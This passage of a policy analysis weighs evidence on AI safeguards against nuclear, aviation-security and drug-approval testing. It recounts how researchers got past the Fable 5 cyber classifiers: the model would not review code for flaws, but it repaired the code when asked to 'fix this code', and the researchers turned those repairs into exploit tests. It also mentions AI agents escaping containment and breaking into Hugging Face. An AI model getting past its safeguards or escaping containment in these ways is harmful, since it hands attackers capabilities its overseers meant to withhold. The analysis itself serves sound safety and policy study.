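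A plant that passes has shown only that it can handle the kind of attack the NRC anticipated. Lyman writes that before September 2001 the main concerns were vehicle bombs and ground assaults. The September 11 attackers had considered crashing a hijacked airliner into a nuclear plant near New York, and the NRC still doesn't require plants to defend against attacks from the air. Tests of AI safeguards have the same limitation, and developers usually decide for themselves which attackers their safeguards must stop, whereas a plant owner can't make the test easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

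Plant owners will soon have more influence over the test. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records changes that the commissioners approved in April 2026. Owners will take a larger part in writing the scenarios, and the results will be presented as lessons for correcting weaknesses. After the current cycle ends in 2028, each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC observes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that security inspections will need about half the previous resources after a wider overhaul, and that the agency will still review and approve the scenarios.

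In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and objected that plants would have a conflict of interest. The NRC replied, according to Gardner's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*, that this concern is much smaller when an exercise is for training and plants no longer pass or fail it. That is a fair answer if the purpose is to train guards, but an exercise that nobody can fail can't show whether a plant would withstand an attack. The commissioners also told NRC staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to notice once the plants run the exercises themselves.

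The US government has tested airport screeners without warning. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints at American airports in 67 of 70 tests. If those tests were a fair sample, the true failure rate was probably between about 88% and 99%. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration and ordered retraining.

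The checkpoints missed almost everything that the investigators carried, yet nobody blew up an American airliner in the years around those tests. Someone who judged the checkpoints by that record would have concluded that they worked well. The checkpoints may have deterred attackers who didn't know how poorly they performed, but the screeners' ability to find bombs can't reasonably explain the lack of bombings.

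Staged attacks are the closest of these practices to AI red teaming, and their results need similar caution. An airport test that counts smuggled items doesn't show whether a terrorist could have built a working bomb, just as a jailbreak test that counts harmful answers doesn't show whether anyone could use them. But an intruder who fails at a power plant may be dead or in prison, while someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot may lose only an account and can usually try again. A failure rate that seems tolerable for a guarded site could therefore be too high for a chatbot.

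### Drugs that nobody can test on patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects trials in patients before it approves a drug. Researchers can't deliberately infect people with anthrax or smallpox, and there are too few natural cases to study. Under the Animal Rule, which took effect in 2002, the FDA can approve a treatment for such a threat on the evidence of animal studies if four conditions hold:

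- Scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison does its damage and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species that is a well-established model for humans.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
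- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

The manufacturer still has to test the drug's safety in people. It also has to study how well the drug works in patients if an outbreak or attack ever makes that possible.

In July 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox, a disease the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980. Researchers had tested the drug on monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus, two close relatives of the smallpox virus. At high enough doses, more than 90% of the treated animals survived, while most untreated animals died. The manufacturer tested the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers.

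Monkeypox virus also causes mpox in humans, and outbreaks soon let researchers test tecovirimat in patients. In August 2024 the US National Institutes of Health reported that the drug had not made lesions heal faster in a trial with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This doesn't show that the drug would fail against smallpox. Researchers had given the animals lethal doses of virus and measured survival, whereas only 1.7% of the patients in the trial died, too few to tell whether the drug saves lives. But the result was disappointing, since the monkeys had survived the same virus, and no further animal study could have revealed it.

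The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about surrogate measures. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. CAST compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It randomised only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so the surrogate measure had improved in every participant.

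| Group | Patients | Deaths from any cause | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and drugs that suppressed them could also cause other, fatal rhythm disturbances. Without the placebo group, doctors would have seen 92% of their patients survive with steadier heartbeats, and many would have credited the drugs.

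A surrogate measure of AI safety could mislead in a similar way, because a safeguard also affects what developers and attackers do. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of the harm from a model, and the developer relies on it to release a model that is 20 times as dangerous as the last one, which had no safeguard. Results on jailbreak tests would improve greatly, but the expected harm to the public would double.

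The animal studies used animals in place of patients but still measured survival, while CAST involved real patients whose extra heartbeats had been used as a substitute for survival. A typical red-team test makes both kinds of substitution, using hired testers in place of attackers and forbidden answers in place of harm. Developers therefore have to argue separately that the testers resemble real attackers and that withholding those answers prevents harm. They have much more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

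### Which conditions AI safeguards meet

The FDA could accept animal evidence for tecovirimat partly because scientists knew how the drug works. It blocks a protein that the viruses in the animal studies need to spread from cell to cell, and smallpox virus has nearly the same protein. AI classifiers are less well understood. Developers know how a classifier stops an answer it has flagged, but they can't reliably predict which disguised requests it will miss. It is also unclear how much blocking an answer matters, because novices with unguarded models were no more likely than others to complete the core tasks in the largest laboratory trial. The mechanism is clearer for limits on an agent's permissions. An agent without a password can't log in with it, though it may find another way in, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

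Reactor engineers also had data on individual parts. AI developers have some too, such as how often a classifier catches known attacks, how long repairs take and how quickly staff respond to alerts. These figures would be enough to compare two designs or find the slowest step in a response, but not to calculate the total risk, because nobody has measured how many serious attackers there are or how often barriers outside the model would stop them.

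AI safeguards compare worst with protections in other sectors on stability. A power plant keeps its basic design for decades, so results from mock assaults held every three years may still apply reasonably well between tests. A developer that changes its model or safeguards every three months would need to test twelve times as often to keep its evidence equally current. Automated attacks make frequent testing affordable, but a thorough expert test can take weeks, and the developer may have changed the system again by the time it ends.

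Realistic attackers are the condition that developers come closest to meeting. Red teams, bounties and the GAO's covert test have all involved skilled people trying to get something the safeguard was supposed to withhold. The largest gap is in testing against the most capable attackers, since few tests imitate a state programme that spends a year on one target or has someone inside the company. Novices also seldom do the testing, although many safeguards are mainly meant to stop them.

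Follow-up after approval revealed the limits of tecovirimat and the harm that CAST found in drugs already on the market. AI developers can follow up faster than drug companies because every request passes through their computers. They can look for jailbreaks that their testers missed, check what banned users had already obtained, and repair the safeguard the same day. But they can't see what happens in a user's laboratory, and they have no equivalent of the placebo group. The nearest substitute for measuring effectiveness is a small controlled trial with a harmless task, such as Anthropic's comparison of people who used a guarded AI, an unguarded AI or no AI.

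### The dispute over borrowed methods

AI researchers have borrowed most openly from safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote two early proposals to use them for frontier AI, by Clymer and others and by Buhl and others. To support the idea, Clymer's group mentions six safety-critical industries in the United Kingdom that already use safety cases, and Buhl's lists nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Developers and the UK AI Security Institute have since built on this work.

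Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. The success of safety cases in other industries supports using them for AI only to the extent that AI developers do what those industries did. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update the case until they retire the system. AI developers usually start with a finished model and argue that tests have found no unacceptable danger. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one check on those decisions.

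The comparison with engines is a little unfair to AI developers, who can't choose the parts of a neural network one by one as an engineer chooses turbine blades. But they do make early decisions that affect the risk, such as which biological data to use in training, and a safety case could cover those decisions. Feakins and colleagues therefore don't reject the analogy, and they want AI developers to identify hazards from the beginning and gather evidence at every stage. Their example covers models with dangerous weapons knowledge and models that deceive their developers.

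Others doubt the safety case itself, the format borrowed from other sectors. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about documents that merely confirm what a company had already decided, which they call "paper safety". The Reactor Safety Study is an example. Wellock writes that officials had wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, and that the study's summary presented the low probabilities with more assurance than the data justified. Engineers could use the study's method to make reactors safer once they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

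Feakins and colleagues also note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, because accidents and deliberate attacks call for different arguments. Most frontier AI safeguards with published evidence are meant to stop deliberate misuse, so the mock assaults are a better model for them than the reactor calculations. The most useful feature to copy is an independent tester with an agreed threat and a real chance of failing the defender. Sandboxes and agent monitoring are harder to classify, because an agent may find a weakness by accident or search for one as persistently as a human attacker would.

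## The Fable 5 suspension and the grading of jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model because of evidence about its safeguards. Neither the government nor Anthropic claimed that anyone had used the weakness in an attack. They drew opposite conclusions from what was apparently the same test, and the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

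### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it had classifiers meant to withhold the dangerous part of its hacking ability. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

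Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours red teaming the model before release and that none had found a universal jailbreak. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Fable 5's model card reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both can be true, because a jailbreak can work in long tasks without working for a wide range of requests. Still, someone who read only the statement would think the safeguards had held up better than they did.

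Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a bypass within about two days. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed their report at Anthropic's request and described it in a blog post. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers asked it to "fix this code" (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts by hand. An attacker could use the same process to learn where the flaws were, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

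Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with officials on 11 June during a call about something else. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials that evening to share the report, and at least five other companies called too. Amazon's only public statement was that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details. This could mean that officials had asked for Amazon's view, but Amazon didn't say.

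Someone at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could have access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

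### Two readings of the same bypass

Officials believed the bypass had released the abilities the safeguards were meant to withhold. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described it as a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking ability of Mythos. Sacks said, according to Tom's Hardware, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

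Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration exploit. Those test results come only from Anthropic. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen as a reviewer, acknowledged that attackers could also use the technique but argued that its value to defenders outweighed the risk. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument, though Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

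The test supports less than either side claimed. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If weak models can also find these flaws, Fable 5's success doesn't show that the bypass unlocked Mythos's abilities. But a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, so the bypass might still have helped more on a harder target.

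In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment that could have settled this. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not. One group would attack it using Fable 5 and the bypass, another would use the two weaker models, and neither group would know where to look. If the first group did no better, the bypass would have added little.

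### When other models can do the same

A jailbreak adds no harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, for example from GPT-5.5 without a bypass. The R Street Institute, another think tank, objected that the technique also worked on GPT-5.5, on which the government had imposed no similar controls. An official had told Axios that other models didn't reach the level of Mythos. That would explain why the government worried more about Fable 5, but only if the bypass gave access to abilities at that level.

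The argument is weaker when every developer can use it. If five models all give the same dangerous help, withdrawing one prevents nothing, because attackers can switch to the other four. Each developer can truthfully say this about its own model, even though withdrawing all five might prevent a lot of harm. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, therefore supports the argument better than any other model on Anthropic's list, because no order to American developers would have removed it.

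Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to recall a model, essentially all releases of frontier models would stop. Earlier tests support this. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than narrow ones, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. But Sacks described a different standard, under which a developer that learns of a serious bypass must fix it or withdraw the model until it does. A developer could meet that standard if it knew what counted as serious and had time to make the fix. In 2025, Anthropic had needed at least 90 minutes to build and evaluate an improved classifier, not counting the time to release it. If that was still true, Anthropic could not have released a fix within 90 minutes and could only have withdrawn the model.

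### The case for acting first

Officials could reasonably suspend a model before they knew how bad a jailbreak was. thezvi, who considered the Fable 5 jailbreak trivial, summarises the argument with a bear that escapes its cage and eats two flowers. The damage is negligible, but the keeper now knows the cage doesn't hold. He accepts this reasoning for many near misses but rejects it here because he thinks nothing had escaped. He still thinks it would have been better politics for Anthropic to take Fable 5 down when asked and argue its case afterwards.

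A suspension can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials saw a 5% chance that the bypass was as bad as they feared, in which case it would cause $2 billion of damage a day. The expected damage from leaving the model up would be $100 million a day, and suspending it would make sense if the suspension cost less than that, including the lost work of defenders who used the model. If further tests lowered the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage would fall to $10 million a day, and the same suspension might no longer be justified. Acting first is therefore easiest to defend for a few days, while someone checks, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

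Worry about a bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to trusted organisations. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over foreign access, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). thezvi, citing The Verge, thinks the concern about China came from confusion with that earlier incident. The Decoder reports that a source told Axios the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the government's poor relations with Anthropic.

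The government published neither the order nor the reasons for it when the export controls began, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the jailbreak contributed to the decision, or whether the same finding about another company's model would have led to the same response.

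### The repair

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is blocked gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her second prediction was at least partly right, since Anthropic conceded that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though it gave no figure for the increase.

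The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still find the flaws described in Amazon's report, because the classifier intercepts the request and leaves the model's ability unchanged. Someone using a different technique might still get through. Even with the known technique, if each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 63% of attackers would get through at least once in a hundred tries. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

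Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department restricted Fable 5 either before hearing from its own testers or for reasons that their tests didn't address. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason for lifting the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion usually means that goods reach people who aren't supposed to have them, so the term fits the worry about foreign access at least as well as it fits the jailbreak.

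Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. They also report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. These conditions leave open what kind of jailbreak would be enough for him to do so.

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks for the model. That result doesn't cover narrow bypasses, so another one like Amazon's may remain.

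### Two scales for the same problem

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with partners including Amazon. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- On how many kinds of target or task does it work?
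- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

According to SecurityBrief UK, the four scores add up to an initial level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the weakness will take long to repair, but they can't lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, though Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit" and gives no measured factor. If the factor were three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

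The first question is whether the jailbreak gives the attacker anything new. If it doesn't, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy the technique is. The Fable 5 bypass would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's reading of Amazon's report. On the administration's reading, the gain would be close to the maximum. The bypass would also score very high for effort and availability, because it was a three-word request that newspapers had printed. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, which an experiment could answer.

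In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a common scheme that covers only cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the fullest public description of the scores. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Each of the four scores runs from 0 to 3. The table applies them to two invented jailbreaks. The narrow one is a short phrase, copied from a forum, that makes a model slightly better than existing tools at finding one kind of flaw. The universal one unlocks nearly everything the safeguards withhold, but finding it required very expensive computing, using it takes some skill, and only its discoverer knows it.

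| | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | Narrow | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 3 | 1 |
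| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 7 | 7 |

Adding the scores isn't enough, because these jailbreaks have equal sums. The Forum therefore uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling, which should give the universal jailbreak the higher final rating. If the researcher publishes that jailbreak with software that runs it automatically, its last two scores rise to 3 and its sum rises to 12, the maximum, even though neither the model nor the safeguard has changed.

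The Forum advises against relying on the scheme yet. It is taking comments until 21 December and plans to test the scheme on different jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

CNAS had proposed its own four criteria while Fable 5 was still offline. Neither industry scheme has a separate score for one of them, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or throughout a long task that an agent carries out alone. CNAS also wants government bodies to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and choose a response based on the results, ranging from a repair to limiting access to verified users to withdrawing the model. The June dispute had no assessor other than the developer and the officials who had already demanded a withdrawal, and this process would have provided one.

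### What a grade adds

Pass-or-fail grading either treats a jailbreak that reveals nothing new the same as one that gives access to everything the model can do, or counts only universal jailbreaks. Cybersecurity companies faced a similar problem with software flaws, which are too numerous to repair all at once. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, named after the standard severity score for software flaws, concludes from that experience that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a common measure of severity, so that people know what to repair first.

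Grades would also make red-team results more informative. If 3,000 hours of testing produced 30 low-rated jailbreaks, three medium ones and none rated high, a developer could report about one low-rated jailbreak per 100 hours and one medium one per 1,000. By the rule of three, the rate of high-rated jailbreaks would be at most one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. If the developer reported only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, readers would learn only about the high-rated ones, and they could not have inferred how soon a bypass like Amazon's would turn up.

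A jailbreak gets the same grade whether testers found it in five hours or 5,000. The likelihood half of the Forum's scheme covers the use of a jailbreak that someone has already found and doesn't estimate how many others exist. Nobody can grade a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret, which is one reason AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls for better ways for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

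Grades from different years aren't comparable, because both schemes measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it that month, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a large advantage. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

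This is sensible for deciding what to repair, but it makes falling grades a poor sign of improving safety. Suppose attackers could cause 10 units of harm a year with public tools alone, and 40 with a jailbroken model. If public tools improve until they allow 100 units, and the jailbroken model allows no more than that, the harm the jailbreak adds falls from 30 units to zero, while the harm attackers can do with public tools rises tenfold. A developer could even lower the grades of future jailbreaks by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards, because that model would become part of the baseline.

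## How much evidence a legal mandate needs

Unlike the Fable 5 order, which applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks, a statute covers many developers and may stay in force for years. Legislators therefore have to decide in advance how much evidence they need, which depends mostly on what the law makes developers do. Limited evidence can justify a duty to test safeguards and publish the results, but a ban on releasing models without proof of safety needs much more.

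### Four duties

A legislature that requires developers to test their safeguards and publish the results has to show only that a serious danger is plausible and that outsiders lack useful information. Recent events support that case quite well. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of its biology bounties, and the public learned of the warning signs of May and June 2026 only after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the tests reveal that a safeguard is useless, the requirement has worked. However, published details can help attackers, and a good result on an easy test may reassure people who should be worried.

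A law could instead name a kind of safeguard, for example by requiring classifiers on any model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators would then need evidence that classifiers prevent harm without too great a burden. They have some, since Anthropic's later classifiers need little computing power and are hard to break. But designs change faster than statutes, and a law requiring Anthropic's paired classifiers of early 2025 would have preserved their weakness to code words and hindered the switch to the single classifier that replaced them.

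A duty to reach a measured level of protection avoids this problem because it leaves the design to the developer. The law might require, for example, that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours. Such a requirement makes sense only if different testers get similar results and better results mean less harm. Neither condition holds yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective, to compare them across models, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

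The most demanding duty would keep a model off the market until its developer had proved it safe. Under the other duties, the model stays available while its safety is disputed. Such a law couldn't require a statistical record, because a developer would need about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a model with safeguards causes fewer than one per thousand years. The law would have to accept other evidence, as the Animal Rule does for drugs, and specify what qualifies. A safety case built around a risk model is the obvious candidate, but several of its most important inputs are guesses.

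| Duty | What legislators need to show | Most useful evidence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and disclose | A plausible danger and missing information | Near misses, unpublished test results | Whether the tests are hard enough |
| Use a named safeguard | It prevents harm at a reasonable cost | Red teaming, refusal rates, computing costs | Designs that soon go out of date |
| Reach a measured level | A repeatable measure that tracks harm | Standard sets of attacks, contests | The link between attack effort and harm |
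| Prove safety before release | A danger large enough to justify a ban by default | Risk models, uplift trials | The number of attackers and the strength of other barriers |

The absence of a catastrophe gives little support to any of these duties, and little to the case against them.

### What courts ask for

American courts rarely make a legislature prove that its laws will work. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore require classifiers without showing a judge that they prevent attacks. Judges are stricter when a law restricts speech. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court said the government must show that the harm is real and that the law will materially reduce it. Developers could argue that a model's answers, or the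 reports a law makes them publish, are protected speech. Courts have not settled how far they will accept that argument.

Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which has to justify its rules in a way that Congress doesn't. The federal workplace safety agency, for example, cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the agency hadn't first found that the old level posed a significant risk. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the justices, said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant.

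Those examples describe the risk to one person, and catastrophes look small by that measure. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 Americans. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but each American's annual risk is only about one in 3.4 million. An agency bound by a similar statute would have to explain why it should consider total expected deaths. The Court allowed the agency in that case to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The ruling also interpreted only one statute, so Congress could write an AI law that doesn't require a finding of significant risk.

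In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the highway safety agency's decision to cancel a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that the rule's benefits had become too uncertain, because manufacturers chose belts that owners could easily detach. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, and said that an agency can't justify a decision merely by pointing to substantial uncertainty. If an AI regulator required 500 hours of red teaming, it would similarly have to explain why it hadn't chosen 50 hours, or identity checks on users. It would also have to justify any later decision to withdraw the requirement for lack of evidence.

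The same year, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* showed that an agency can have wide latitude when direct evidence is impossible to get. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, which would take thousands of years to check. The Court upheld the assumption because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in its analysis. It said courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. An AI agency could probably defend an uplift model on this basis if it disclosed which inputs were guesses and made cautious assumptions.

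That deference covers scientific judgement, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have decided for themselves what a statute means. An agency would therefore struggle to justify blocking AI releases under a vague or old law.

The leading European Union case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). In 1998, the EU banned feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to healthy animals to make them grow faster, because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. An EU scientific committee had advised that the practice posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already imposed its own ban. The manufacturer sued, and the Court of First Instance upheld the EU ban. It held that the precautionary principle lets EU institutions act before anyone has fully demonstrated a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based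 on conjecture. They need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and the measure must be proportionate.

Rules for containing AI agents would easily pass the *Pfizer* test, since agents have already escaped and broken into other companies' systems. Rules against biological misuse would probably pass too. The largest laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit, but models have helped people with written plans, and newer ones are more capable. A rule against models that hide their abilities on their own initiative would be less certain to pass, since the UK AI Security Institute had not observed this in its tests as of its December 2025 report.

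Courts ask whether lawmakers had adequate reasons, so a law can survive every challenge and still prevent nothing.

### The dispute over acting before proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that legislators who wait for strong evidence may never get it, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and disasters without precedent leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Those successes helped make engineers complacent, although at 95% confidence nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

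They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies now pay for much of the research on AI. Developers have another reason to leave dangers unrecorded, because a memo describing one may later help someone sue the company. Some evidence may therefore never exist unless a law requires developers to document the dangers they find.

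Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States and the United Kingdom one each. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had fully adopted independent risk assessments.

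They underestimate the burdens. Registering a model may take little more than paperwork, but an independent assessment requires access to unguarded models and the time of people who could otherwise be repairing safeguards. Each outsider given access also increases the risk that secrets will leak. These burdens may well be justified.

Rishi Bommasani is prominent among those who want rules tied more closely to evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise an earlier article in which he and 16 others called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They say its proposals were too vague to act on and that five of the 17 hadn't disclosed their ties to industry. But the two camps are closer than this criticism suggests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count predictions, simulations, adversarial tests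 and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm, so by their definition legislators don't have to wait for a disaster.

This camp also worries about the opposite mistake of regulating too early, which can lock in a bad method. One remedy is to agree beforehand on what new evidence would trigger a stricter rule. People who expect dangerous uplift next year and people who expect it in twenty years could both accept this, because each side expects the other to be proved wrong.

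Others want proof of safety much sooner. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers should estimate the total risk remaining after all safeguards, including dangers nobody has thought of, and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They would accept guesses as long as developers published them for others to criticise. That would improve on frameworks in which developers call a risk acceptable without saying how large it is. But it would be a poor basis for a licence, because a developer could get one by guessing low.

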